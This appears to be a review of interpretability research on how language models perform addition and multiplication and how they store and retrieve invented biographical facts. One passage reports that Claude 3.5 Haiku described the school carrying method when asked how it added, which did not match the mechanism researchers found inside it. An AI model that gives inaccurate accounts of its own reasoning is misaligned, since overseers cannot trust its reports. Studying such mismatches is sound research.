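| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to give 2 the highest score, but adding the second widens its lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers on the circle, a network that used any single frequency would score the right answer less than 0.002 above the best wrong one. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The waves at these frequencies all peak at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

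Several observations pointed to this algorithm. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present in the embeddings to any notable degree. Five cosines, one for each frequency that the network used, explained 95% of the variance in its logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. The evidence from the embeddings has limits, because the sixth frequency was clearly present there but the rest of the network made little use of it.

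The interventions are more convincing. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the 433 neurons with their formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the five cosines and five sines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 (the natural logarithm of 113) that a network gets by giving every answer the same probability.

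Once they knew the five frequencies, they could go back through training to see when the algorithm had appeared. For one measure, they removed these frequencies from the logits and computed the loss on the training questions, which shows how much the network depends on the algorithm. For the other, they kept only these frequencies, which shows how well the algorithm works by itself. They found three phases, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data:

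- **Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400).** The network fits the training questions without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** The network comes to depend on the five frequencies and its weights shrink, but training and test loss stay flat.
- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** Weight decay removes what remains of the memorized solution, and test loss suddenly falls.

The sudden improvement in grokking therefore came after thousands of epochs of gradual change. This fits Varma and colleagues' account of two competing circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls grokking the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely. It notes that researchers usually derive the measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge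 that their measures can't predict when the sudden improvement will happen.

### A different algorithm for the same table

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this algorithm the Clock and show that networks can also learn another, which they call the Pizza. They trained two one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, a standard one and one with constant attention, which gives every token the same weight whatever the input. Both learned to place the numbers on circles, but the network with constant attention then added them using the Pizza algorithm.

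The Pizza algorithm averages the two inputs' points on the circle, whereas the Clock algorithm adds their angles. Modulo 7, for example, the midpoint between the points for 5 and 4 lies at 231.4 degrees. The pair 0 and 2 has the same answer, and its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 51.4 degrees. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to identify the line, regardless of which half the midpoint is on. The two halves are like opposite pizza slices. Treating them the same takes an absolute value, which MLP neurons can compute easily. The Clock has to multiply values that depend on one input by values that depend on the other, which attention can do because it multiplies vectors by weights that themselves depend on the input.

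Pizza scores carry an extra factor:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, which has the same answer, because the points for 3 and 6 are almost opposite and their midpoint is close to the center. A Pizza network's confidence should therefore depend on the difference between the two numbers. Zhong and colleagues observed this in the network with constant attention but not in the standard one. When they reduced the constant-attention network's embeddings to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, because the circles compensate for the pairs that any one of them handles badly.

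Within single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's outputs. The Clock formula explained 75% of it, even though this network doesn't use the Clock. A high percentage of explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a network uses an algorithm, unless researchers have compared that algorithm's formula with alternatives.

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues blended normal and constant attention in different proportions. As the share of normal attention rose, networks of a fixed width switched quite sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share before they switched. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers in these experiments had circular embeddings, and among those with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. The others arranged the numbers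 along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyze in detail. Since many of these networks had artificially weakened attention, the percentages don't show how common circles are in standard transformers. The experiments do show that networks can fill in the same table perfectly with different algorithms, so reconstructing one network doesn't tell us how another works.

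### Numbers as waves in pretrained models

Ordinary sums don't wrap around, so a model has to compute the size of the answer as well as its position on a circle. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that a pretrained model computes both. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It answered 99.74% of the held-out questions correctly.

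"Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition" applied a language model's final output step to the contribution of each attention and MLP module, which shows the answers that each module makes more likely. On a problem whose answer was 108, some modules raised the scores of all numbers close to 108. Others raised the scores of all numbers with the same remainder after division, such as the even numbers. The Fourier transform splits such patterns into waves, which the paper calls Fourier features. The slow waves gave the approximate size of the answer, and the fast ones, with periods close to 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, narrowed down its last digit.

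To test whether the model relied on them, Zhou and colleagues filtered out the slow waves or the fast ones (those with periods of about ten or less) and measured accuracy again:

| Filtered modules | Accuracy without slow waves | Accuracy without fast waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit this explanation. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model was often off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, it missed by less than 6.

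The fast waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on the same sums, it developed no fast waves. Its accuracy was 94.44%, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) reached only 53.95% from scratch, but it reached 100% in each of five runs when its pretrained embeddings were held fixed and all other weights started out random. This is strong evidence that the embeddings matter. These results also complicate the comparison with modular arithmetic, where small networks develop waves without any pretraining. A likely reason for the difference is that a network can get close to the answer in ordinary addition by tracking size alone, which doesn't work when the numbers wrap around.

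The evidence is weaker for models that Zhou and colleagues did not fine-tune. GPT-J and Phi-2, two open models, showed similar waves when the prompt included four solved examples. The researchers couldn't inspect the activations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they point out that every error these models made was a multiple of ten. Such errors are consistent with a model finding the last digit separately, but any method that sometimes loses a carry could also produce them.

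*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without fine-tuning. The models scored 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%, respectively, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The paper describes the vector for a number a as a weighted combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. It calls this shape a generalized helix, because a circle combined with a steadily rising height forms a helix. The height gives the number's size, and the circle with T = 10, for instance, gives its last digit.

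Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the description on GPT-J by patching. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and inserted the helix for the right one. This raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's actual vector, so the nine quantities recovered about 86% of the effect. Nine directions chosen by a standard statistical method raised it by 6.13, and nine powers of a raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the fit isn't just a result of having many adjustable weights. However, the helix did worse than the nine statistical directions for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. They take this as a sign that the models may represent numbers in further ways that addition doesn't need.

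### Moving and combining the numbers

The two numbers are at different tokens, but the model has to produce the answer at the last one, usually the equals sign. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. Twenty of the 448 heads accounted for 83.9% of the effect of patching all of them, and eleven of the 28 MLPs accounted for 95% of the effect of all MLPs. With all but 1% of the neurons fixed at their average values, the model still correctly answered 80% of the questions it had originally got right. Replacing the inputs to the remaining 1% with values from formulas based on the helix preserved about three quarters of that performance.

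In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) found a similar division of labor in GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model with 44 layers. Like Zhou and colleagues, they converted intermediate vectors into output tokens to see what the model would answer at each stage. On sums with results up to 520, the numbers from the question appeared after attention modules but never among the top predictions after an MLP. The right answer began to emerge around layers 35 to 40 and became the clear top prediction only at the very end. For smaller sums, the answer was ready by about layer 33. They then replaced attention outputs with those from a question that differed in one number or in the operator. Removing the information about the plus sign at layer 14 lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 30%. These replacements show that particular attention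 modules matter, but they don't measure how much of the model's addition the whole account explains.

In 64% of cases, one of the two numbers appeared as the top prediction after some attention module and the other didn't. Baeumel and colleagues suggest the model works like a function, taking one number as its input and gradually changing the other into the result. But their method only finds information that already has the form of an output token, and a number stored as a helix might not have that form. They also suspect the missing number is present in a less explicit way. Kantamneni and Tegmark found attention heads in GPT-J that carry both numbers, so the imbalance could come from the method.

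Zhou and colleagues seem to disagree with both studies, because attention in their model contributed much to computing the last digit. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a few late heads that move the finished helix from earlier MLPs to the logits. Filtering such heads would lower accuracy even if the MLPs had computed the last digit. Fine-tuning may also have changed the mechanism. Baeumel and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL without fine-tuning and found that it could not add and showed no clear division between attention and MLPs.

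### Heuristics and lookup tables

Evidence from individual neurons suggests a less orderly process. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on the four basic arithmetic operations, without fine-tuning. They used patching to find the components that matter, then replaced all the others with their averages. The logit of the right answer stayed at 96% of its normal level, where 0% is its level when every component is averaged. In the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B, 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough for correct answers.

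Nikankin and colleagues then plotted the activity of these neurons for every pair of numbers. Many followed a simple rule. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this neuron slightly favors 158, as do other neurons with unrelated rules, and their combined effect gives 158 the highest logit. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a collection of rules of thumb that work independently. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. These rules explained most of the behavior even early in training, so there was no sign of the switch from an earlier mechanism that occurs in grokking.

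The 96% figure shows that the circuit contains the right components but not how they work, and it comes only from questions that the models answered correctly. The 91% figure shows that most of the neurons fit a rule, meaning that the questions that activate the neuron and the questions that the rule covers overlap by at least 60%.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found rules of this kind in the company's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for the model's MLPs with 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than neurons because each is rarely active. They then traced how these features influenced one another as the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated that the sum was near 92. Another, which works like a lookup table of one-digit sums, gave the last digit as 5 because the first number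 ends in 6 and the second in 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which was not the method they had found inside the model.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no written sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes count from 1959, it helped predict the publication year 1995 (1959 + 36). Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 in the original model changed the prediction to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. This intervention is good evidence that the lookup step is real and that the model reuses it. Lindsey and colleagues do not quantify how much of Claude's addition the two paths explain. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the examples they present are the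 successful ones.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Much of the evidence from the two studies is compatible, although their titles suggest that one finds trigonometry and the other finds no algorithm at all, in two of the same models. The helix describes how the model stores the numbers, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them. A neuron that is active for every even sum follows a wave with a period of 2, and whether a sum ends in 5 depends on its position on a circle of ten. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 could use the height of the helix and its slowest circle. Nikankin and colleagues describe Fourier features as one part of a more complex mechanism.

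The accounts differ mainly on how the model gets from the two separate numbers to their sum. The Clock would multiply sines and cosines, using the same formula for all pairs, while a lookup table would have separate entries, such as one for 6 and 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that GPT-J has helices for a and b before this step and one for a + b after it, but they say they could not isolate the step itself. Their claim about the Clock is therefore unproven, since small networks with circular embeddings can use the Pizza algorithm instead. They also found the helix for a + b less important in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of their three models. Claude's lookup features are more direct evidence about this step, but the method used to find them favors features that are rarely active, so it might divide one smooth calculation into many separate entries.

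Two ideas from the small networks also apply to pretrained models, which represent numbers with periodic functions and combine several incomplete clues that together fit only the right answer. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies with no special meaning, such as 14 and 35, whereas pretrained models use periods of 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal notation. Pretrained models also need a separate estimate of size. No one has yet explained a pretrained model's addition as completely as Nanda and colleagues explained their network, where a few formulas could replace most of the neurons with almost no effect on performance.

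All the main results on pretrained models also come from numbers that were single tokens or had at most two digits. The newest model studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku, dates from October 2024. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Google's Gemma-2-9B splits every number into digits, so it must need additional steps to combine them.

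## Multi-digit addition learned from scratch

When every digit is a separate token, a model writes a sum one digit at a time from left to right, but carries move from right to left. For example, 499 + 500 is 999, while 499 + 501 is 1000. Changing the last digit of the question changes the first digit of the answer, because a carry starts in the last column and runs through all three. To get the first digit right, the model has to work out this whole chain in a single forward pass.

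Writing the answer backwards makes the task easier. Take 478 + 365, which is 843:

| Digit written | Normal order (843) | Reversed order (348) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8, from 4 + 3 and a carry not yet worked out | 3, from 8 + 5 = 13 |
| Second | 4, from 7 + 6 and a carry not yet worked out | 4, from 7 + 6 + 1 = 14 |
| Third | 3, from 8 + 5 | 8, from 4 + 3 + 1 |

In reversed order, the same small rule produces every digit. Counting columns from the right, with digits aᵢ and bᵢ and an incoming carry cᵢ, the rule is

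sᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10

and the next carry is 1 if aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ is at least 10, otherwise 0. The model doesn't need to write the carries down, because it can infer them from the digits already on the page. If 8 + 5 produced a 3, the column must have passed 9.

### Digit order and written steps

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, measured how much this helps. They trained a transformer with six layers and 10.6 million weights from scratch on sums of two numbers with up to three digits, using four formats:

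| Format | Training text for 128 + 367 | Examples needed for 100% accuracy | Tokens per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 128+367=495 | Not reached (just over 85% with 10,000) | 13 |
| Reversed | 128+367=594 | About 2,500, or over 4,000 | 15 |
| Short steps | The digit and carry for each column, then 495 | 2,000 | 64 |
| Detailed steps | Each column worked out in full, then 495 | 1,000 | 281 |

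The paper gives both figures for the reversed format, in different comparisons. Written steps reduced the number of examples needed, but the reversed format needed the fewest training tokens, because an example with detailed steps is almost 19 times as long as a reversed one. As the sums grew to ten digits, the plain format needed more and more examples, while the other three needed a fairly constant number.

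Lee and colleagues checked whether the reversed model had learned the column rule by replacing the first two digits of its answer with wrong ones and letting it write the third. That digit was exactly right 81% of the time and never off by more than 1, as expected if the model adds the correct column but sometimes misjudges the carry. The plain model got the third digit exactly right only 50% of the time. For that model, the third digit was the units digit, which doesn't depend on any carry, so the model must have been relying on the preceding digits.

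Accuracy in the reversed format rose from near zero at about 1,000 training examples to 100% at about 4,000. Lee and colleagues compare learning addition to filling in a table in which every entry is its row number plus its column number, so a modest number of entries determines all the others. For numbers below 100, a standard table-filling algorithm and the transformer both began to succeed at around 1,500 examples. The algorithm can't fill a row in which every entry is missing, but the transformer was still almost perfect when half of all the numbers never appeared in training, because it had seen their digits in other numbers. Its knowledge of digits was partly tied to their position. When the digit 5 never appeared in the units place during training, accuracy on sums with a 5 there fell to 66%.

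### Numbers longer than any in training

None of these formats led to length generalization. A model trained on reversed sums of one-digit and three-digit numbers failed on both two-digit and four-digit numbers. Another, trained on plain sums of up to seven digits, failed on eight. The errors are visible in the detailed steps, where a model trained on up to three digits copied 8465 as 8, 4, 6 and then added the shortened numbers. Even when Lee and colleagues supplied every step of 8465 + 3541 and the model only had to copy out the result, it wrote 1206 instead of 12006.

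These errors have more to do with the positions of digits than with addition itself. Attention compares the vectors of tokens and ignores their positions unless the vectors encode them. A common solution is to learn a vector for each position in the text and add it to the vector of the token there. But training never adjusts the vectors for positions that no training example reaches. Positions in the text also don't show which digits belong in the same column, because the distance between the two numbers' units digits changes with the length of the numbers.

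In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) restart the position count at the beginning of each number. They write numbers in reverse, units digit first, so every units digit gets the same position vector, every tens digit gets the next one, and so on. They call these vectors Abacus embeddings. During training, the count starts at a random value between 1 and 100, so the model learns vectors for high positions even though the training numbers are short.

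McLeish and colleagues trained on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits, using one graphics processor for a day. On longer sums of up to 100 digits, a standard transformer with Abacus embeddings got 92.9% completely right. A variant that ran the same layers repeatedly and received the input again each time reached 99.1%. The models could handle up to 120 digits, six times the training length, compared with a previous best of two and a half times. An earlier method marked matching digits with letters, as in a6b7c5 + a1b6c3 = a7b3c9. This doubled the length of the answer, and depending on the random seed, the models were either nearly perfect on 100 digits or scored zero at 90. McLeish and colleagues report averages over three runs, which makes their result more trustworthy. But they reversed the numbers and told the model which digits belong together, so the experiment shows that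 a transformer can extend the column rule once someone has solved the alignment problem for it.

Cai, Lee and colleagues found in *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) that training on a related task can also extend the length of the numbers a model can add. They trained small transformers on reversed addition with up to 16 digits and on other tasks with up to 32. Models trained on addition alone failed soon after 16 digits, but some of those also trained on reversed subtraction could add numbers of close to 32 digits. Training also extended the range when the other tasks were to give the column sums without carrying and to mark where carries arrive. For 478 + 365, written from the right, these are 3, 3, 7 and 0, 1, 1, and adding them column by column gives the answer 3, 4, 8. The model was therefore trained on both parts of addition at full length and had to extend only the step that combines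 them.

Cai and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanation, that the model just needed to see longer inputs, by showing that addition didn't improve when the longer task was to copy the first number. But the benefit varied considerably across five random starting points, and accuracy on 17 to 32 digits went up and down during training. Accuracy stayed low beyond 32 digits, so the other task had extended addition only to its own range of lengths and hadn't taught the models to add numbers of any length.

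### The order in which models learn the digits

In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer about the same size as Lee and colleagues' on a million sums of four numbers below 1,000, and tracked the error rate for each digit of the answer. The model learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, tens and units. The order was the same for sums of two numbers, and when the model wrote the answer in reverse. If reversal makes the column rule easy to learn, the model should have learned the units digit first, as a child does.

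They explain this using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity narrows down another. If one of the four numbers starts with 9, the sum is likely to be larger, so the first digit of an input gives some information about the first digit of the answer. The last digit of an input, by itself, gives no information about the last digit of the answer, which could still be any digit depending on the other three numbers. Lower columns become informative once the model can predict the carry out of them. For example, when adding two numbers, if a column contains a 7 and produces no carry, the answer digit in that column must be 7, 8 or 9.

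To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of each reversed answer with a random one. The model then failed to learn any of the lower digits, and its error rates were near 90%, as expected from guessing. Because the random digits might have disrupted training, they also tried keeping the correct answers but not training the model to predict the thousands digit. The model still did no better than chance on the lower digits. Randomizing the units digit didn't prevent the model from learning the others. These results are good evidence that the higher digits helped the model learn the lower ones. They don't show how the trained model adds, because Zhao and colleagues didn't examine its internal workings. A model could learn the units digit last and still use it to compute carries.

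Zhao and colleagues' reversed model also learned more slowly than the plain one, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues. Differences in the training data may explain this, though neither paper tests that explanation. Lee and colleagues included all 100 sums of one-digit numbers and oversampled short numbers, so the units rule appeared in isolation. Zhao and colleagues drew numbers uniformly, which makes short ones rare, and their task of adding four numbers also allows carries of up to 3.

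Zhao and colleagues call the general pattern shattered compositionality, meaning that a model learns the parts of a procedure in the wrong order or all at once, and the parts then interfere with each other. They studied the consequences on two other tasks. In one, the model compared two four-digit numbers that, in the test pairs, differed in a single digit. Its errors on pairs that differed in the thousands digit first fell, then rose when it began learning to answer "equal" from the three matching digits, then fell for good. In the other, the model sorted four numbers. It sometimes combined pieces of two inputs into numbers that weren't in the list, for example by swapping the last digits of 6589 and 6682. It made such errors in 6.6% of cases when the hundreds digits and the units digits implied opposite orders, as they do here, and in 3.6% when they implied the same order. Its error rate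 on ordinary test lists was 1.7%. The gap is clear, but the average comes from ten late checkpoints, which gives little indication of how much separately trained models would vary.

The learning order persisted in networks of 20 million and 100 million parameters, and in Pythia-1B, a pretrained model with a billion parameters, when it was fine-tuned on the same sums. Two formats that split the numbers by place value before adding changed the course of learning but didn't produce the human order.

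To check pretrained models more widely, Zhao and colleagues added up to six clauses to each of 50 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In a story about a man selling DVDs, each new clause had more customers buy more DVDs. All ten open models became less accurate as the number of clauses grew, and a common error was to omit a term or count it twice. This is weak evidence that the models have the same fault as the small transformers. Longer problems give any solver more chances to make a mistake, and a model that handled each clause correctly 95% of the time would get only about 74% of the six-clause additions right. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show a shared mechanism. The models also date from 2024 and have at most nine billion parameters.

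### Multiplication and running sums

Reversing the digits helps much less with multiplication. Each column of a product adds up several pairs of digits, and carries from all the earlier columns can affect it. For 12 × 34, the units column is 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so the model should write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which gives 408. In general, the running sum for column k is

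ĉₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ (over all pairs with i + j = k) + the carry from column k − 1

and the digit to write is the remainder of ĉₖ after division by 10.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with all digits reversed. On new products, it got about 81% of individual digits right but about 1% of whole answers. It learned the digits at both ends but never the four in the middle, where the most products of digit pairs are added together. A twelve-layer transformer did no better.

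However, the two-layer design was large enough to reach 100% accuracy. Bai and colleagues achieved this by training the same network on examples that included written steps, removing some of the steps after each pass through the data until only the question and answer remained. They found that the first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier tokens, where the second layer collected them. They could also read the running sum from this network's activations much more accurately than from those of the failed network.

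Bai and colleagues therefore tried a more direct remedy. They trained a network without written steps but added a second objective, which rewarded two attention heads for encoding ĉₖ at each digit of the answer. The two-layer network then got 99% of the products right. Together, these experiments distinguish what a network can represent from what ordinary training finds, which would be difficult on a task without known intermediate values. They don't show that ordinary training always fails on multiplication, and Bai and colleagues cite a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters that reached 95%.

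They attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning dependencies between distant tokens. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that these distances arise from writing the problem as a single line of text. If the products of digits are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, a rule involving only neighboring cells is enough, and the paper reports a 321-parameter model that uses such a rule. This supports the main lesson from addition, that the difficulty of a task depends heavily on its layout. But a language model receives its text as a line, so the objection changes the explanation of the failure more than its practical importance.

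### What carried over to pretrained models

Lee and colleagues repeated their comparison on GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had already seen a great deal of ordinary arithmetic. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples in each format. The largest version then scored as follows:

| Format | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2% | 0.1% |
| Plain | 34% | 84.8% |
| Reversed | 80.9% | 66.0% |
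| Short steps | 88.7% | 15.4% |
| Detailed steps | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Only the detailed steps helped with both addition and subtraction. Reversal improved addition but made subtraction worse, perhaps because the model first had to unlearn the usual way of writing numbers. Written steps are now common in large models as chains of thought. Lee and colleagues took the format from earlier work and showed that it helps even a model that was never trained on ordinary text.

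The way a model splits numbers into tokens also affects addition in larger networks. GPT-2's tokenizer can divide numbers of the same length in different ways, and Lee and colleagues found that putting spaces between the digits, which forces one token per digit, improved its addition. Among later models, Llama3.1-8B treats a two-digit number as a single token, unlike Gemma-2-9B.

Some of the findings on length extend to pretrained models. Cai and colleagues repeated their experiments on SmolLM-360M, a small pretrained model, and again found that related tasks helped the model add longer numbers while copying did not. When they fine-tuned successive checkpoints of the model on short sums, the later ones did better on longer sums, so general pretraining had also helped.

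Other remedies remain specific to small models. McLeish and colleagues showed that Abacus embeddings work alongside the position encodings common in language models, but tested the embeddings only on arithmetic and sorting, not ordinary text. The running-sum objective requires the experimenter to know the correct intermediate values in advance, and Bai and colleagues present it only as a remedy for multiplication.

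## Invented biographies and how models store facts

A model that has learned the column rule can add numbers it has never seen, but it can't work out a person's birthday from a rule. It has to store the date in its weights during training and retrieve it when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li study these two steps in Part 3 of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that includes the check on Joe Biden's birth year. They invented every person in the training data, so the models can't have learned the facts anywhere else.

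### The dataset

Part 3.1 uses invented biographies of 100,000 people. A program gives each person a unique name and draws five attributes at random: a birth date, one of 200 birth cities, one of 300 universities, one of 100 majors and one of 263 employers. A sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is always the city of the employer's headquarters. The program then writes one sentence per attribute, choosing from about 50 templates for each. In one example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. The first sentence contains her name, and the others use a pronoun. For a more natural version, Allen-Zhu and Li had Meta's Llama write the biographies from the same facts.

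They trained a transformer of GPT-2's design, with 124 million parameters (weights), from scratch on these texts. They call this stage pretraining because the biographies take the place of the web text used to train an ordinary language model. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same kinds of questions about the other half, counting only exact answers as correct. Its training had included the second half's biographies but no questions about them. To answer, the model had to learn from the first half which fact each kind of question was about, then find that fact among those it had stored.

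### Reciting a fact and answering a question

In the simplest version, each person has one biography and the sentences always come in the same order. The model learned these texts almost perfectly. Given a biography up to the point where an attribute begins, it correctly predicted the attribute's first token more than 99% of the time. It was then fine-tuned to answer questions about half of the people. On questions about the other half, it got only 9.7% right on average, and its best result was 33%, for birth dates. A model with 682 million parameters also failed, after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

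The result changed completely when the same facts appeared in varied forms during pretraining:

| Biographies in the pretraining text | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One per person, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

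Every row used the same training settings, so the improvement came from the variety of the text, not extra training. Using the person's full name in every sentence also helped, as did adding French translations, which brought accuracy to about 40%.

Mixing questions into pretraining is another remedy besides varied text. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this with the questions about the first half of the people, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half correctly, even with one biography per person. However, it learned in an odd order. It first picked up facts about the first half from the questions themselves, then connected them to the biographies, and only then began to answer questions about the other half. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past papers. Questions made up four fifths of the training entries, far more than in ordinary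 pretraining.

Not every fact needs rewriting, either. Another experiment added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although each of them still had a single biography. With the biographies that Llama wrote, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The model seems to have learned a way of storing biographies from the celebrity examples and applied it to everyone. Adding general English text did not have this effect, so the varied examples apparently have to resemble the facts they are meant to help with. This matters for real models because web text describes famous people in many ways and most other people in few.

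### Where the model stores the facts

To explain the difference, Allen-Zhu and Li used probing, in which researchers train a simple classifier to read a piece of information from a network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present at that point. They gave the model a biography and, just before each of its six attributes, tried to read all six from the last layer. They kept the network frozen apart from a small adjustment to its embeddings.

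When the model had seen one biography per person, the classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the token right before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had linked Meta to the preceding text as a whole rather than to Anya, as if it had learned that whoever was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton and studied communications at MIT works for Meta. This is enough to recite the biography without relying on the name, because a birth date and a birth city alone have more than 13 million possible combinations and so nearly always single out one person among 100,000. It also explains why questions about birth dates were the easiest to answer, since only the name comes before them in these biographies.

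With five wordings and shuffled sentences, the classifier could read all six attributes almost perfectly at the first place, before the biography had mentioned any of them. When the sentence order varies, only the name always comes before the employer, so the model has to attach the employer to the name.

Fine-tuning couldn't repair the first kind of storage because a question contains the name but none of the text that leads to the fact. The model learned to answer its fine-tuning questions by memorizing the answers for the first half of the people, and nothing in those questions made the facts about the other half retrievable from their names. Fine-tuning may instead have made the model forget the biographies. To check this, Allen-Zhu and Li also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Accuracy on the other half improved only slightly.

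In a second set of probes, the model received only a person's name, and a classifier predicted the person's attributes from the model's activations. Across all versions of the dataset, the classifier's accuracy closely matched how well the model answered questions after fine-tuning. This supports the explanation, but it is only a correlation. The evidence for the effect of varied text is stronger, because those experiments changed only the text.

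Training a model to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, as BERT does, didn't solve the problem. The model did well on birth dates and majors but badly on the other attributes. Its accuracy was high only for single words and for values whose parts are independent, such as the month, day and year of a date. In "Bellevue, WA", by contrast, it can fill in "Bellevue" from the neighboring "WA" without linking the city to the person.

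### Using a stored fact

A model that can retrieve a fact from a name may still be unable to use it for anything else. In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li started from the model trained on five shuffled wordings, which could give nearly everyone's birth date and 98% of majors. They tested four uses of these facts, again fine-tuning the model on questions about one group of people and testing it on questions about another.

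The simplest task is retrieving part of a fact, or two facts at once. A model that could give a complete date could still do badly when asked for the year alone. The biographies give dates as month, day and year, and the model apparently needed to write the month and day before it could produce the year. Order also mattered for pairs of facts. If the employer had always come before the work city in pretraining, the model could give both in that order, but accuracy dropped sharply when it had to give the city first.

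For classification, they asked whether a person was born in an even month. They also gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked for the remainder after division by 5. For comparison, they asked which of two people had the later birth month or the luckier major, and how far apart the two scores were. In half of the training examples of one version, the answer began with the relevant fact, such as "October", which serves as a short chain of thought. After fine-tuning on 50,000 people, the accuracies were as follows:

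| Question | Guessing | No written facts in training or testing | Written facts in training only | Written facts in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd birth month | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Later birth month | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Major's score modulo 5 | 20.0% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 99.3% |
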